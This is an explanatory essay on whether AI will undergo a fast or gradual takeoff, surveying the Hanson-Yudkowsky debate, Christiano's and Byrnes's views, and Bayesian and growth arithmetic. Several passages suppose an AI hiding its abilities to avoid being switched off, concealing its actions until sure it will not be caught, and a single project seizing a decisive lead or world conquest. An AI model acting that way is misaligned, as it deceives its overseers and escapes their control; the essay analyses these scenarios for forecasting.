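# Evidence That Would Tell Fast Takeoff from Gradual AI Progress: Brain Complexity, Capability Trends and Architecture

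## What the dispute is about and how evidence bears on it

*Takeoff* means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI of far greater ability. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how it will happen. On the fast-takeoff view, it will include a sudden, large jump in capability, probably within one project. On the gradual view, each capable system will follow a slightly worse one, so capability will rise continuously, though perhaps steeply. The dispute matters for preparation because a gradual takeoff would give developers and governments a series of weaker systems to learn from, while a sudden one might give them almost none.

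### The debate of 2008 and its restatement

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the event he expected, a "fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant that one AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson mainly disputed "local", whereas most critics, Yudkowsky remarked, disputed "fast".

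In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson agreed that hardware would eventually carry most of the world's intelligence. But he doubted that one machine in a basement, knowing hardly anything at the start, could outcompete the rest of the world. He granted a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and was glad to have people working on it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky never quite agreed on how fast the fast scenario was. Hanson took it to mean that an AI would go from insignificance to world conquest in about a week, which he estimated as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky objected that he expected some years of development before a critical point, with rapid growth after it, and that his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping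 it secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

Ten years later, the question returned in a form that was easier to investigate. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, complained that the debate had changed few minds and began collecting people's reasons for expecting a jump. AI Impacts published her collection as *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do the whole range of human intellectual work. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had much the same idea at the same time. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one, which moved the dispute to what happens before superhuman AI exists. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*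 describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side from Hanson, who had expected the first human-level machines to be uploaded human brains. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Trend, speed and lead

"Fast takeoff" combines three claims: that progress will break from its earlier trend, that it will take little calendar time, and that one project will pull ahead of all the others. Any of these could be true while another is false.

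AI progress could become fast without a break in the trend. If AI helps to build better AI, each round of improvement could come a little sooner than the last. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since no single step is large, though people living through it might not notice the difference. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, also distinguishes the sudden emergence of AGI from explosive growth afterwards.

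Whoever starts an acceleration does not necessarily gain control of the world. By Hanson's account, farming and industry each made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster, yet Edinburgh, an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, did not take over the world. It needed other places to trade with, and other places could copy it. A project might also gain a decisive lead without a jump in progress, if it kept a modest advantage long enough. Grace thought this was possible but less likely, so a break in the trend would still make a decisive lead more probable.

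The simplest way to classify takeoffs is by how long they last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff is moderate on that scale, although it includes the kind of jump Hanson disputed.

Christiano proposed a different test. The gradual view, which he calls slow takeoff, is right if world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) If output doubles in a single year with no earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff was fast.

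His gradual path is still very fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So the "slow" scenario has the world economy growing nearly seven times as fast as it does today, and then speeding up further. It might also begin earlier, because weaker AI systems would already be transforming the economy and helping with research. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the label because people predictably hear it as a claim that powerful AI is far off. It suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

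Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, ran the same comparison over estimates of past world output. For each doubling, he looked for an earlier one that had taken no more than four times as long. Two doublings appear to fail this test. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less, but he called this case less clear because the figures for that period are so sparse. The Industrial Revolution counts as gradual. The test measures how abruptly growth sped up compared with what came before, so even a change spread over six thousand years can count as a fast takeoff.

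The test has two weaknesses as a way of settling the dispute. First, output may be a poor gauge of what AI can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists regulation among Yudkowsky's objections, since a government can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they work, while a dangerous AI needs nobody's approval. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also hide its abilities. In either case, output could stay flat while capability rose smoothly, and the result would look like a fast takeoff even though capability had never jumped. Second, the world economy has not yet doubled in four years, and by the time it doubles in one, it will be too late for anyone to prepare, so anyone who wants to know sooner has to look for indirect evidence.

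### What counts as a discontinuity

Much of that indirect evidence concerns breaks in trends. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single technological advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. In its example, the 2007 record on a long-running rating list of chess programs was above trend by just over five years of progress at the earlier rate.

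The size of a discontinuity depends on the trend before it. In an invented example, the best program has been gaining 50 rating points a year when a new one arrives 260 points above it. That jump equals 5.2 years of progress, but if the earlier trend had been 130 points a year, it would equal only two. Measuring a discontinuity therefore requires judging which stretch of history sets the trend and whether to draw it as a straight line or a curve, and AI Impacts acknowledges using judgement here. It also excludes cases where a measure goes from zero to something for the first time, because these can be infinitely large without being interesting. For example, the first scooter of a given brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand.

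The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of trend. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The AI's IQ is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but its effect on the world is flat and then nearly vertical. Both sides could claim that this history proved them right, so a claim that progress "was continuous" has to specify what was measured.

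### Architecture, content and modules

Hanson and Yudkowsky traced much of their disagreement to whether a mind owes its power mainly to its architecture or to its content. Hanson explained the difference using New York City. The city's architecture is its overall design, including the layout of its streets and the routes of its pipes and subway lines. Its content is the particular things that millions of people know and the jobs they do within that design. The fire service is a module, a part with its own structure and job.

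A module can be part of either the architecture or the content. A city's planners, for example, may have included a fire service in the original design, or the city may have added one later, as a special-purpose tool, after a bad fire. Modules in a brain or a program can also have either origin, so counting them does not by itself show whether the system's abilities come from its architecture or its content.

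Hanson argued that a better street plan in an empty desert would not draw people away from New York, because a city works well mainly by getting a great many details right. If minds are like that, capability has to accumulate, and many people will contribute to it. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture comes mostly from deep insights, so a team that found the right insights could leap past everybody else.

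Hanson and Yudkowsky applied their intuitions to Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleagues wrote common-sense knowledge into a machine by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier work that the main reason AI programs learn slowly is that they know so little, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, and he feared Cyc no more than he would fear a dictionary program.

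The boundary between architecture and knowledge is less clear than the city analogy suggests. Hanson and Yudkowsky did not draw it precisely, and Yudkowsky classed knowing to look for causes in the world as architecture, although it is also a kind of knowledge. When someone claims that evolution built a lot or a little into the human brain, it helps to ask whether the built-in part is architecture or knowledge.

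### How far a finding should move anyone

Since Hanson allowed Yudkowsky a small chance and Christiano allowed fast takeoff a third, the dispute is one of degree. Evidence will seldom refute either view. It can only make one more probable than before, and the tool for working out how much is the likelihood ratio: how probable the finding is if one view is true, divided by how probable it is if the other is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

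odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

To illustrate with arbitrary numbers, someone might start with odds of 1 to 4 for fast takeoff against gradual progress, a probability of 20%. If they then learn something that is twice as probable under fast takeoff as under gradual progress, the odds double to 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 33%.

Imagine 100 possible worlds, 20 with a fast takeoff and 80 with a gradual one. Suppose the finding turns up in 60% of the fast worlds and 30% of the gradual ones, or 12 and 24 worlds. Of the 36 worlds with the finding, 12 are fast, so an investigator who finds it should raise their estimate of a fast takeoff from 20% to 33%. Anyone who would raise their estimate if they found it also has to lower it if they look and don't find it. Only 8 of the 64 worlds without the finding are fast, so the estimate should then drop from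 20% to 12.5%.

Now suppose the finding is equally probable under both views, so it also turns up in 60% of the gradual worlds. It appears in 12 fast worlds and 48 gradual ones, and 12 out of 60 is 20%, which is where the person began. The likelihood ratio is 1, so nobody should change their estimate, however striking the finding is. A year of astonishing progress in AI may be strong evidence that powerful AI is near, but if both sides expected rapid progress before the takeoff, it doesn't help distinguish a sudden takeoff from a gradual one.

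This requires each view to make some observations more probable than others, which the views do not always do. When Hanson drew predictions about the history of life and the economy from Yudkowsky's account, Yudkowsky answered that it had not occurred to him to try, and that he thought the path from his theory to the fossil record or to growth figures was too complicated. Hanson replied that if the theory could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect it to. Hanson had a fair point, because a theory that fits nearly any history is hard to refute but also gains little support when the history fits.

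Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Yudkowsky's posts include an example of how to combine evidence correctly. You tell a friend there is an 80% chance that a fair coin landed heads, which means you have evidence of 4 to 1 for heads. Your friend, who trusts your reasoning and has taken your evidence into account, puts the chance of heads at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Your friend must therefore have evidence of 12 to 1 for tails, and you should accept the new figure. But this works only if your sources are independent. If you had both seen the coin in the same bent mirror, you could not simply multiply the odds from your two observations.

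The same applies to findings about takeoff. Suppose the person with odds of 1 to 4 gets two findings, each twice as probable under fast takeoff. If the findings are independent given either view, the odds go to 1 to 2 (33%) and then to 1 to 1 (50%). But suppose the findings are jumps in scores on two different tests, and both happened because one company trained one much larger model. Once the first jump is known, the second is expected under either view, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should stay near 33%. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. How much the second finding should change the estimate depends on how probable it was under each view, given the first. A dozen smooth curves from a dozen benchmarks may provide little more evidence than one of them if the same few models produced them all.

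## The case for a sudden jump

People who expect a sudden jump argue, roughly, that intelligence rests on a small number of principles, and that adding the last missing one turns a design that can do little into one that can do a great deal. They think this design can then improve itself. Yudkowsky's argument relied heavily on self-improvement, while Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a sudden jump even without it.

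### A few missing insights

In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" to describe the event he expected. He pictured a small team that finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

A small team could do this only if few insights were missing, and Yudkowsky guessed about ten. He counted the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as one insight, looked at how much an encyclopedia of cognitive science could already explain, and estimated how many more insights of that size it would take to explain the rest. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand. (In the transcript he also says that the brain probably involves 1,000 deep insights, presumably a slip, since he rules that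 number out a moment later.) He admitted that the estimate was one of his more intuitive claims. He also thought people confuse being puzzled by a problem with knowing that it is hard. Physicists know that a star is hard to build because they know how much hydrogen it takes, but nobody knows how to build a mind, so nobody knows how hard it will be once the confusion clears.

Yudkowsky expected a threshold mainly because humans do science and chimpanzees do not, although their brains have almost the same parts. He expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold. After that, he thought, the first prototype that really worked would matter much more than the small improvements of a large industry. He saw a few major systems working together, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones, while Hanson saw many small contributions.

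### Weak and strong recursion

Hanson and Yudkowsky began their 2008 exchange with Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked why anyone who would not believe this of UberTool should believe it of a small AI team. His real example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse, a working hypertext system and much else in the 1960s, with the explicit aim of using its tools to make better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that developing tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

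Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to speed up the making of further tools. How much an improvement helps depends on how much of the work it touches. If a part that supplies 5% of a system's performance becomes 50% better, the whole system improves by 2.5%. If the part supplied half the performance, the same improvement would add 25%. The difference grows if the improvements repeat. Ten successive gains of 2.5% multiply performance by about 1.3, while ten gains of 25% multiply it by about 9.3. A mouse contributes much less to inventing a better computer than the inventor's own thinking does.

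The improvements also have to keep coming. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates this with a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays him another $500 a year, and thinks he has discovered compound interest. Because he spends the $500, his total earnings after *t* years go from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*, which is still a straight line. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holding would grow by 4% a year and reach about $711,000 after 50 years. Yudkowsky distinguished a strong loop from a weak one by imagining money falling from the sky. The windfall raises the man's earning power from then on if he reinvests half of whatever he finds, but it makes no lasting difference if he buys the same small bond every year regardless.

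Yudkowsky thought that, by this test, using computers to design better computers was a weak loop. Computing power was then doubling about every 18 months. He guessed that the doubling might take 19 months if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old machines, and 17 months if they had machines from ten years in the future. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines and barely notice the cost, though he did not work there and invited correction from anyone who did.

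The loop would be strong if the engineers themselves ran as software on the chips they designed. Suppose chip speed doubles with every 18 months of engineering work. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' work takes nine months, and the 18 months' work after that takes four and a half. Even an endless series of doublings would fit into 36 months. In Yudkowsky's notation, speed ordinarily grows with calendar time *t*, as *s* = e^*t*. For the engineers on the chips, speed depends on *y*, the working time they have experienced, and *y* itself passes at the rate *s*:

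d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

The solution goes to infinity at a finite date, *C*. Yudkowsky pointed out that infinite computation is physically impossible, so the real curve would have to flatten. He did not think the scenario was realistic or even very interesting, because the minds in it get faster but not smarter.

Hanson replied that the model left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include, and that some loops of mutually helpful factors never accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off. He wrote that when effort brings diminishing returns, a process driven by its own output can end up slower than one driven steadily from outside. Another of his 2008 posts gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and can process its own code to make itself faster. If the first pass makes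 it 20% faster, the extra speed might let it find a few more improvements that bring the total to 24%, then 24.8%, but never past 25%.

### How much each improvement pays back

Each gain in the compiler example is a fifth of the one before. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes this kind of ratio with *k*, a symbol from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the gains shrink toward zero, and their total is the first gain divided by (1 − *k*). For the compiler, that is 20% divided by 0.8, or 25%. If *k* is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one.

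He set out three possibilities. If *k* is well below 1, an AI that works on itself soon runs out of improvements, and even millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one would. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI progress resembles the growth of the world economy, which is exponential but slow enough for people to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is far above 1 and each round is short, the first AI to reach that condition far surpasses everyone else.

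The length of a round matters as much as *k*. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small fraction of its neutrons arrived late. If all the neutrons had been immediate, the same *k* would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to prefer quick improvements, such as rewriting its own code or renting more computers, to slow ones like building chip factories. A gain of 0.1% an hour, if sustained and reinvested, would multiply capability more than 6,000-fold in a year.

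Yudkowsky's main evidence for such a high *k* was that the fossil record shows no sign that evolution needed ten times as long for each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors. He also thought the human mind was poorly designed in many ways, so there should be plenty left to improve, and he knew of no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level. He concluded that a self-improving mind will either stall or improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range of steady progress in between. But he conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. He was also unsure whether an AI would take years or seconds to go from the start of runaway self-improvement to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level in nearly every field.

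This argument can explain fast growth, but not a sudden jump by itself. If *k* rose gradually as AI improved, each initial gain would eventually grow to twice its original size at *k* = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99, all before growth ran away. Developers would see the feedback strengthen as *k* rose. For takeoff to come as a surprise, *k* has to go from well below 1 to well above it in very few steps. Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks a few missing insights make most of the difference.

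### Byrnes's version

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the missing insight would be enough by itself to cause a sudden jump. He thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and offers the human brain as proof. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. People with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. People can also learn industrial design, or how to pilot a new robot by remote control, without anyone redesigning their brains.

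According to Byrnes, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack this core. He thinks developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering, and that no amount of either will turn these models into superintelligence. His forecast depends on this belief, but he doesn't argue for it in the post. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

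He imagines that the new kind of AI will look unimportant for years. Once it does anything impressive, it will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with AI-2027, a forecasting scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expects this stage to last two years at most, and possibly less than a week if a single training run goes from the first impressive results to superintelligence. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system of human ability from scratch. His estimate for when all this might begin is "probably 5–25 years".

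Byrnes thinks the gap would be short because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, so they quickly become useful, but he thinks human knowledge limits how far that can take them. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. By the time it can do useful intellectual work that language models can't, it must already have nearly all the parts it needs. It could then pass the human level by running faster, with more neurons and in many copies. Byrnes grants that such systems could also do AI research, but he thinks the critical part would be over by then, a point on which he disagrees with both Yudkowsky and Christiano.

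Byrnes's takeoff looks sudden partly because he starts counting when the new method first does something that language models cannot, which leaves out the years of obscure work before it. As language models improve, the new method has to be better to attract attention, so more of its development goes unnoticed.

Byrnes concedes that technologies with a lot of money at stake rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier, but he gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that simple ideas can be hard to find. Some elegant proofs took mathematicians decades to find.

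### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied under *Foom & Doom 1* that language models also have a simple core, explainable in a guide of about 30 pages, yet getting from that core to current systems took many years of research. Byrnes was not sure what that research had consisted of and asked for a list. In a note added in July 2026, after looking into it, he wrote that the usual account, in which many small algorithmic improvements add up to a huge gain, is somewhat misleading. As far as it is true, he attributes it to language models' reliance on data and computing power, and he does not expect brain-like AI to share that reliance.

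Greenblatt also expected developers to combine the new method with existing models. An early, inefficient version could still learn from human text, and might be useful long before it was complete. Byrnes doubted that imitation would help. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words would get in her way. Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat. Training on assorted computer code makes them better at very different tasks, and humans also learn from other people's behaviour. He thought the important question was whether developers could get any use out of such data, even if the brain's own algorithm could not use it directly. Byrnes also argued that if the mixture is no better than a language model, it has not reached the point from which he starts counting.

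Byrnes challenged gradualists to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt proposed efficiency, since the first working version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. He expected someone with a large computer cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes thinks the 100,000 existing papers on the brain would help researchers fill in missing details quickly once they understood the outline. Greenblatt called this possible but unlikely.

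Greenblatt put a 3% chance on the extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He considered a less extreme jump more likely, with about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20% at any point before vastly superhuman AI. He also treated the huge investment in AI as evidence for the gradual view, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 for a fast takeoff would then move to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

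Another commenter suggested that researchers may already have found the simple core of intelligence. He argued that the transformer, the design behind most language models, and its training method are quite simple, and that people may dismiss them because they expected the core to look different. Several newer architectures perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, so he suspected that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone else replied that this bottleneck might be a limit of the whole approach.

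### Why simplicity is not enough

Both versions depend most on the claim that completing the set of principles makes a very large difference. A short list of principles does not guarantee this. Suppose that intelligence needs ten principles, that researchers find one a year, and that capability with all ten is 100. The table shows capability under three assumptions about how the principles combine.

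| Principles found | Each adds an equal share | Each doubles capability | Nothing works without all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Intelligence is equally simple in all three columns, but only the last contains a discontinuity. In the middle column, capability rises by 50 points in the final year, but that is on trend because it had doubled every year before. A complex design could also produce a discontinuity if it had a thousand parts and did nothing until somebody added the last one.

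Evolution gives some reason to doubt the all-or-nothing case. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that evolution works by small changes, each of which must be useful or at least harmless when it appears. If the brain's algorithm contains, say, 20 innovations, most of them probably helped before the others existed, so AI with only some of them should work to some extent. He added that one innovation could still account for most of the benefit.

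Another commenter answered that engineers might not copy the parts in the order they evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepted that incomplete versions would work less well. He said only that they would not be impressive until the work was almost finished, because a system without an essential part would do nothing that language models cannot already do.

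## The case for gradual progress

People who expect gradual progress rely mainly on two arguments. Hanson argues that a mind has so many parts that no single discovery can improve it much. Christiano argues that even if minds are simple, somebody will build and use a slightly worse AI before anybody builds a very powerful one.

### Many modules

In 2016 Hanson discussed takeoff with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was investigating the risks of advanced AI. Its staff, who had been talking to AI researchers, saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as important as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), would let AI match or exceed human intelligence in crucial ways. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* paraphrases Hanson's reasons for disagreeing. He believed that the brain has many modules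 with different structures, and that a single task may draw on many of them. The more modules there are, the less the whole system gains when one of them improves.

A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows how small the gain can be. It is only an illustration, and Hanson did not use it himself. Suppose one part of a system does a share *p* of the work, and somebody makes that part *s* times as fast. The whole system then speeds up by a factor of

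*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The term 1 − *p* is the time that the other parts still take, and *p*/*s* is the time that the improved part now takes. If the part does half the work, making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.82. If it does one hundredth of the work, the factor is only 1.009, and even an infinitely fast part would raise it only to about 1.01. In a system of 100 equal parts, engineers would have to make 56 of them ten times as fast to double the speed of the whole.

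Yudkowsky used much the same reasoning to explain why Engelbart's mouse did little to speed up invention, so he and Hanson agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about *p*, the share of thinking that one insight can improve. Hanson thinks *p* is small because he thinks the brain has many different parts, a claim neuroscientists can investigate. The formula also deals only with speed. If a new part lets a system do something it could not do before, there is no earlier speed to compare with.

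Hanson expected the brain to be like living things, ecosystems, economies and large programs, which usually improve through many small changes to their details. He also compared intelligence to the world economy, where an innovation mostly helps firms in one industry. For example, Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage over its competitors, but a small one relative to the whole economy. He thought the last half-century of ordinary software was the best guide to how much one insight will achieve, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to be different.

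As in 2008, he doubted that mutually reinforcing factors often produce runaway growth. He thought training in economics makes a fast takeoff seem implausible, while training in computer science makes it easier to believe.

These comparisons are reasonable starting points, but they can't show that intelligence is fragmented. Google's advantage stayed mostly within one industry because better web search does little to help people grow wheat or build ships. An insight into how to learn might help with all three.

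Hanson also gave evidence from AI itself in *Debating Yudkowsky*, written within days of their 2011 debate. He reported that older AI researchers usually see a new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. Most successes, he wrote, come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and the biggest recent ones had come from combining many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Ten years later, Yudkowsky thought events had gone even further against Hanson's view than Yudkowsky himself had predicted, and that general intelligence might need a simpler design than he had once supposed.

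### A simple learner that builds the complexity

In reply to the argument from modules, Open Philanthropy's staff said they did not think it very likely that a few insights would directly improve an AI's performance in many areas. They found it more plausible that a few insights would produce an AI that could quickly learn to improve itself in many areas. The finished system might be very complicated, but its complexity would have come from a small set of learning algorithms.

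The speed-up formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that an improvement affects only one part. In the system of 100 equal parts, doubling the speed of one part makes the whole 1.005 times as fast. But if a learning algorithm builds all the parts, and a better algorithm makes each of them twice as fast, the improvement affects all of the work, so *p* is 1 and the whole system becomes twice as fast.

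Counting the learner as the 101st part would not help. A chess player who has stopped learning can still play, so the learner's share of the work during a game might be zero. The formula would then show no benefit from improving the learner, even though a better learner would have produced a better player.

So Hanson's argument requires the learning process itself to be complicated, not just the adult brain to have many modules. If experience creates most of those modules, they are learned content, and a simple core could still explain them.

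Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes a post in which Hanson wrote that a project would have to get much better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning", which he thought would be very hard for a small team. If he is right, the learner is also made of modules, and the formula applies to learning as well as to performance. Hanson wrote in the same post that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

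Tomasik, who had studied machine learning, found that algorithms matter less than the data used to train them. Hardware limits how much data a system can use, and hardware generally improves steadily, so he expected AI to improve steadily too. Hardware would constrain progress less if enough hardware and data already existed when someone discovered the algorithm. Byrnes expects this because he thinks one gaming graphics card would be enough.

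Small insights might also come very quickly. A commenter on *Debating Yudkowsky* suggested that the first AI to surpass the best human researcher might find 10 or 100 times as many insights a week. The AI's owner could then gain a big lead even if every insight were small. Hanson's argument from modules makes a sudden jump less likely, but it does not rule out a rapid series of small steps.

### A slightly worse version first

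Christiano disagrees with many of Hanson's claims about how messy minds are, and his argument does not depend on them. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an essay about 2021 online discussions published by Yudkowsky's research institute, quotes the central passage. Christiano wrote that for most goals, it is easier to work out how to achieve a slightly worse version than the goal itself. If many people are pursuing the goal and the slightly worse version is almost as good, he argued, somebody will produce that version first.

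Progress could be gradual even if general intelligence rests on one short algorithm. As Greenblatt argued against Byrnes, an early version might be inefficient but still useful. Companies would then sell it, and the world would already be changing by the time a much better version arrived.

Christiano also made the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because owning it for those six months would have been enormously profitable. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this and the other steps of his argument in a long online exchange.

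Christiano gave similar answers to several arguments for a jump. One argument is that AI will suddenly become able to learn anything, given enough time. He replied that if this ability is so valuable, designers will sacrifice speed or money to get it as early as possible, so the first systems to have it will be weak in other ways. Another is that powerful AI will spread much faster than today's AI. He replied that systems of intermediate power will take an intermediate time to spread. He also expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before any that is great at it.

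His argument works only if the slightly worse version is nearly as valuable and many people are looking for it. Yudkowsky challenged both conditions.

### Thresholds with nothing useful below them

Yudkowsky agreed that a powerful AI will have predecessors, but he doubted that they would matter. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, but it produced hardly any power. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not planes that flew 80% slower.

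Yudkowsky thought Christiano was confusing the ingredients of a technology with its results. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as capable as one with all of them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, added only a little to earlier AI methods, yet played far above the trend. He also asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value.

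The Amazon example is weaker than the reactor because a company's market value depends partly on whether it beat its competitors. A slightly worse online shop can be worth very little even if it sells books almost as well. A reactor's output, by contrast, depends on physics. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and *k*, the number of new neutrons per neutron, is 0.999, about 45 are left after 10,000 rounds. If *k* is 1.001, there are about 22 billion.

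Yudkowsky used these two values of *k* to answer Christiano's point about mediocre self-improvement. He accepted that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before one that is great at it, but thought it might come only a month or an hour earlier. His reason was that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to building AI, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution. Christiano's view requires a much longer interval, since he expects the world economy to double over four years before it doubles in one.

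Some thresholds come from an AI's circumstances rather than its ability. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does may do nothing suspicious, because it expects to get caught. Once it is sure it can hide everything, it may act. A small, continuous gain in capability would then produce a sudden change in behaviour.

Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back many uses of AI, but he conceded that somebody might sell a superhuman translation program and make a lot of money from it for six months before a much more powerful AI appeared. He didn't think that would change the outcome, but the concession matters for the takeoff dispute because a superhuman translator would be a useful predecessor of the kind that Christiano expects.

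According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Yudkowsky also thought Christiano was assuming a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for important facts that people could discover but few know. In such a world, everyone can see the path to AGI and knows it will be profitable. Yudkowsky thought the poor preparation for Covid-19 showed that people miss much more than this assumption allows. The heavy investment in AI, which Greenblatt counts in favour of the gradual view, makes a neglected opportunity less likely, but this effect is weaker if nearly all the money goes to one approach and the missing insight belongs to another.

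The same essay describes an exchange in which Rob Bensinger and Rohin Shah discussed whether nuclear weapons are a good comparison for AI. Bensinger argued that anyone who wanted to predict the first atomic bomb should have studied the physics of explosions and spent little time on the first steam engine or telescope. Shah replied that the bomb depended on entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect something exceptional. He saw no comparable reason for AI, unless general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do, and he was not convinced that it is.

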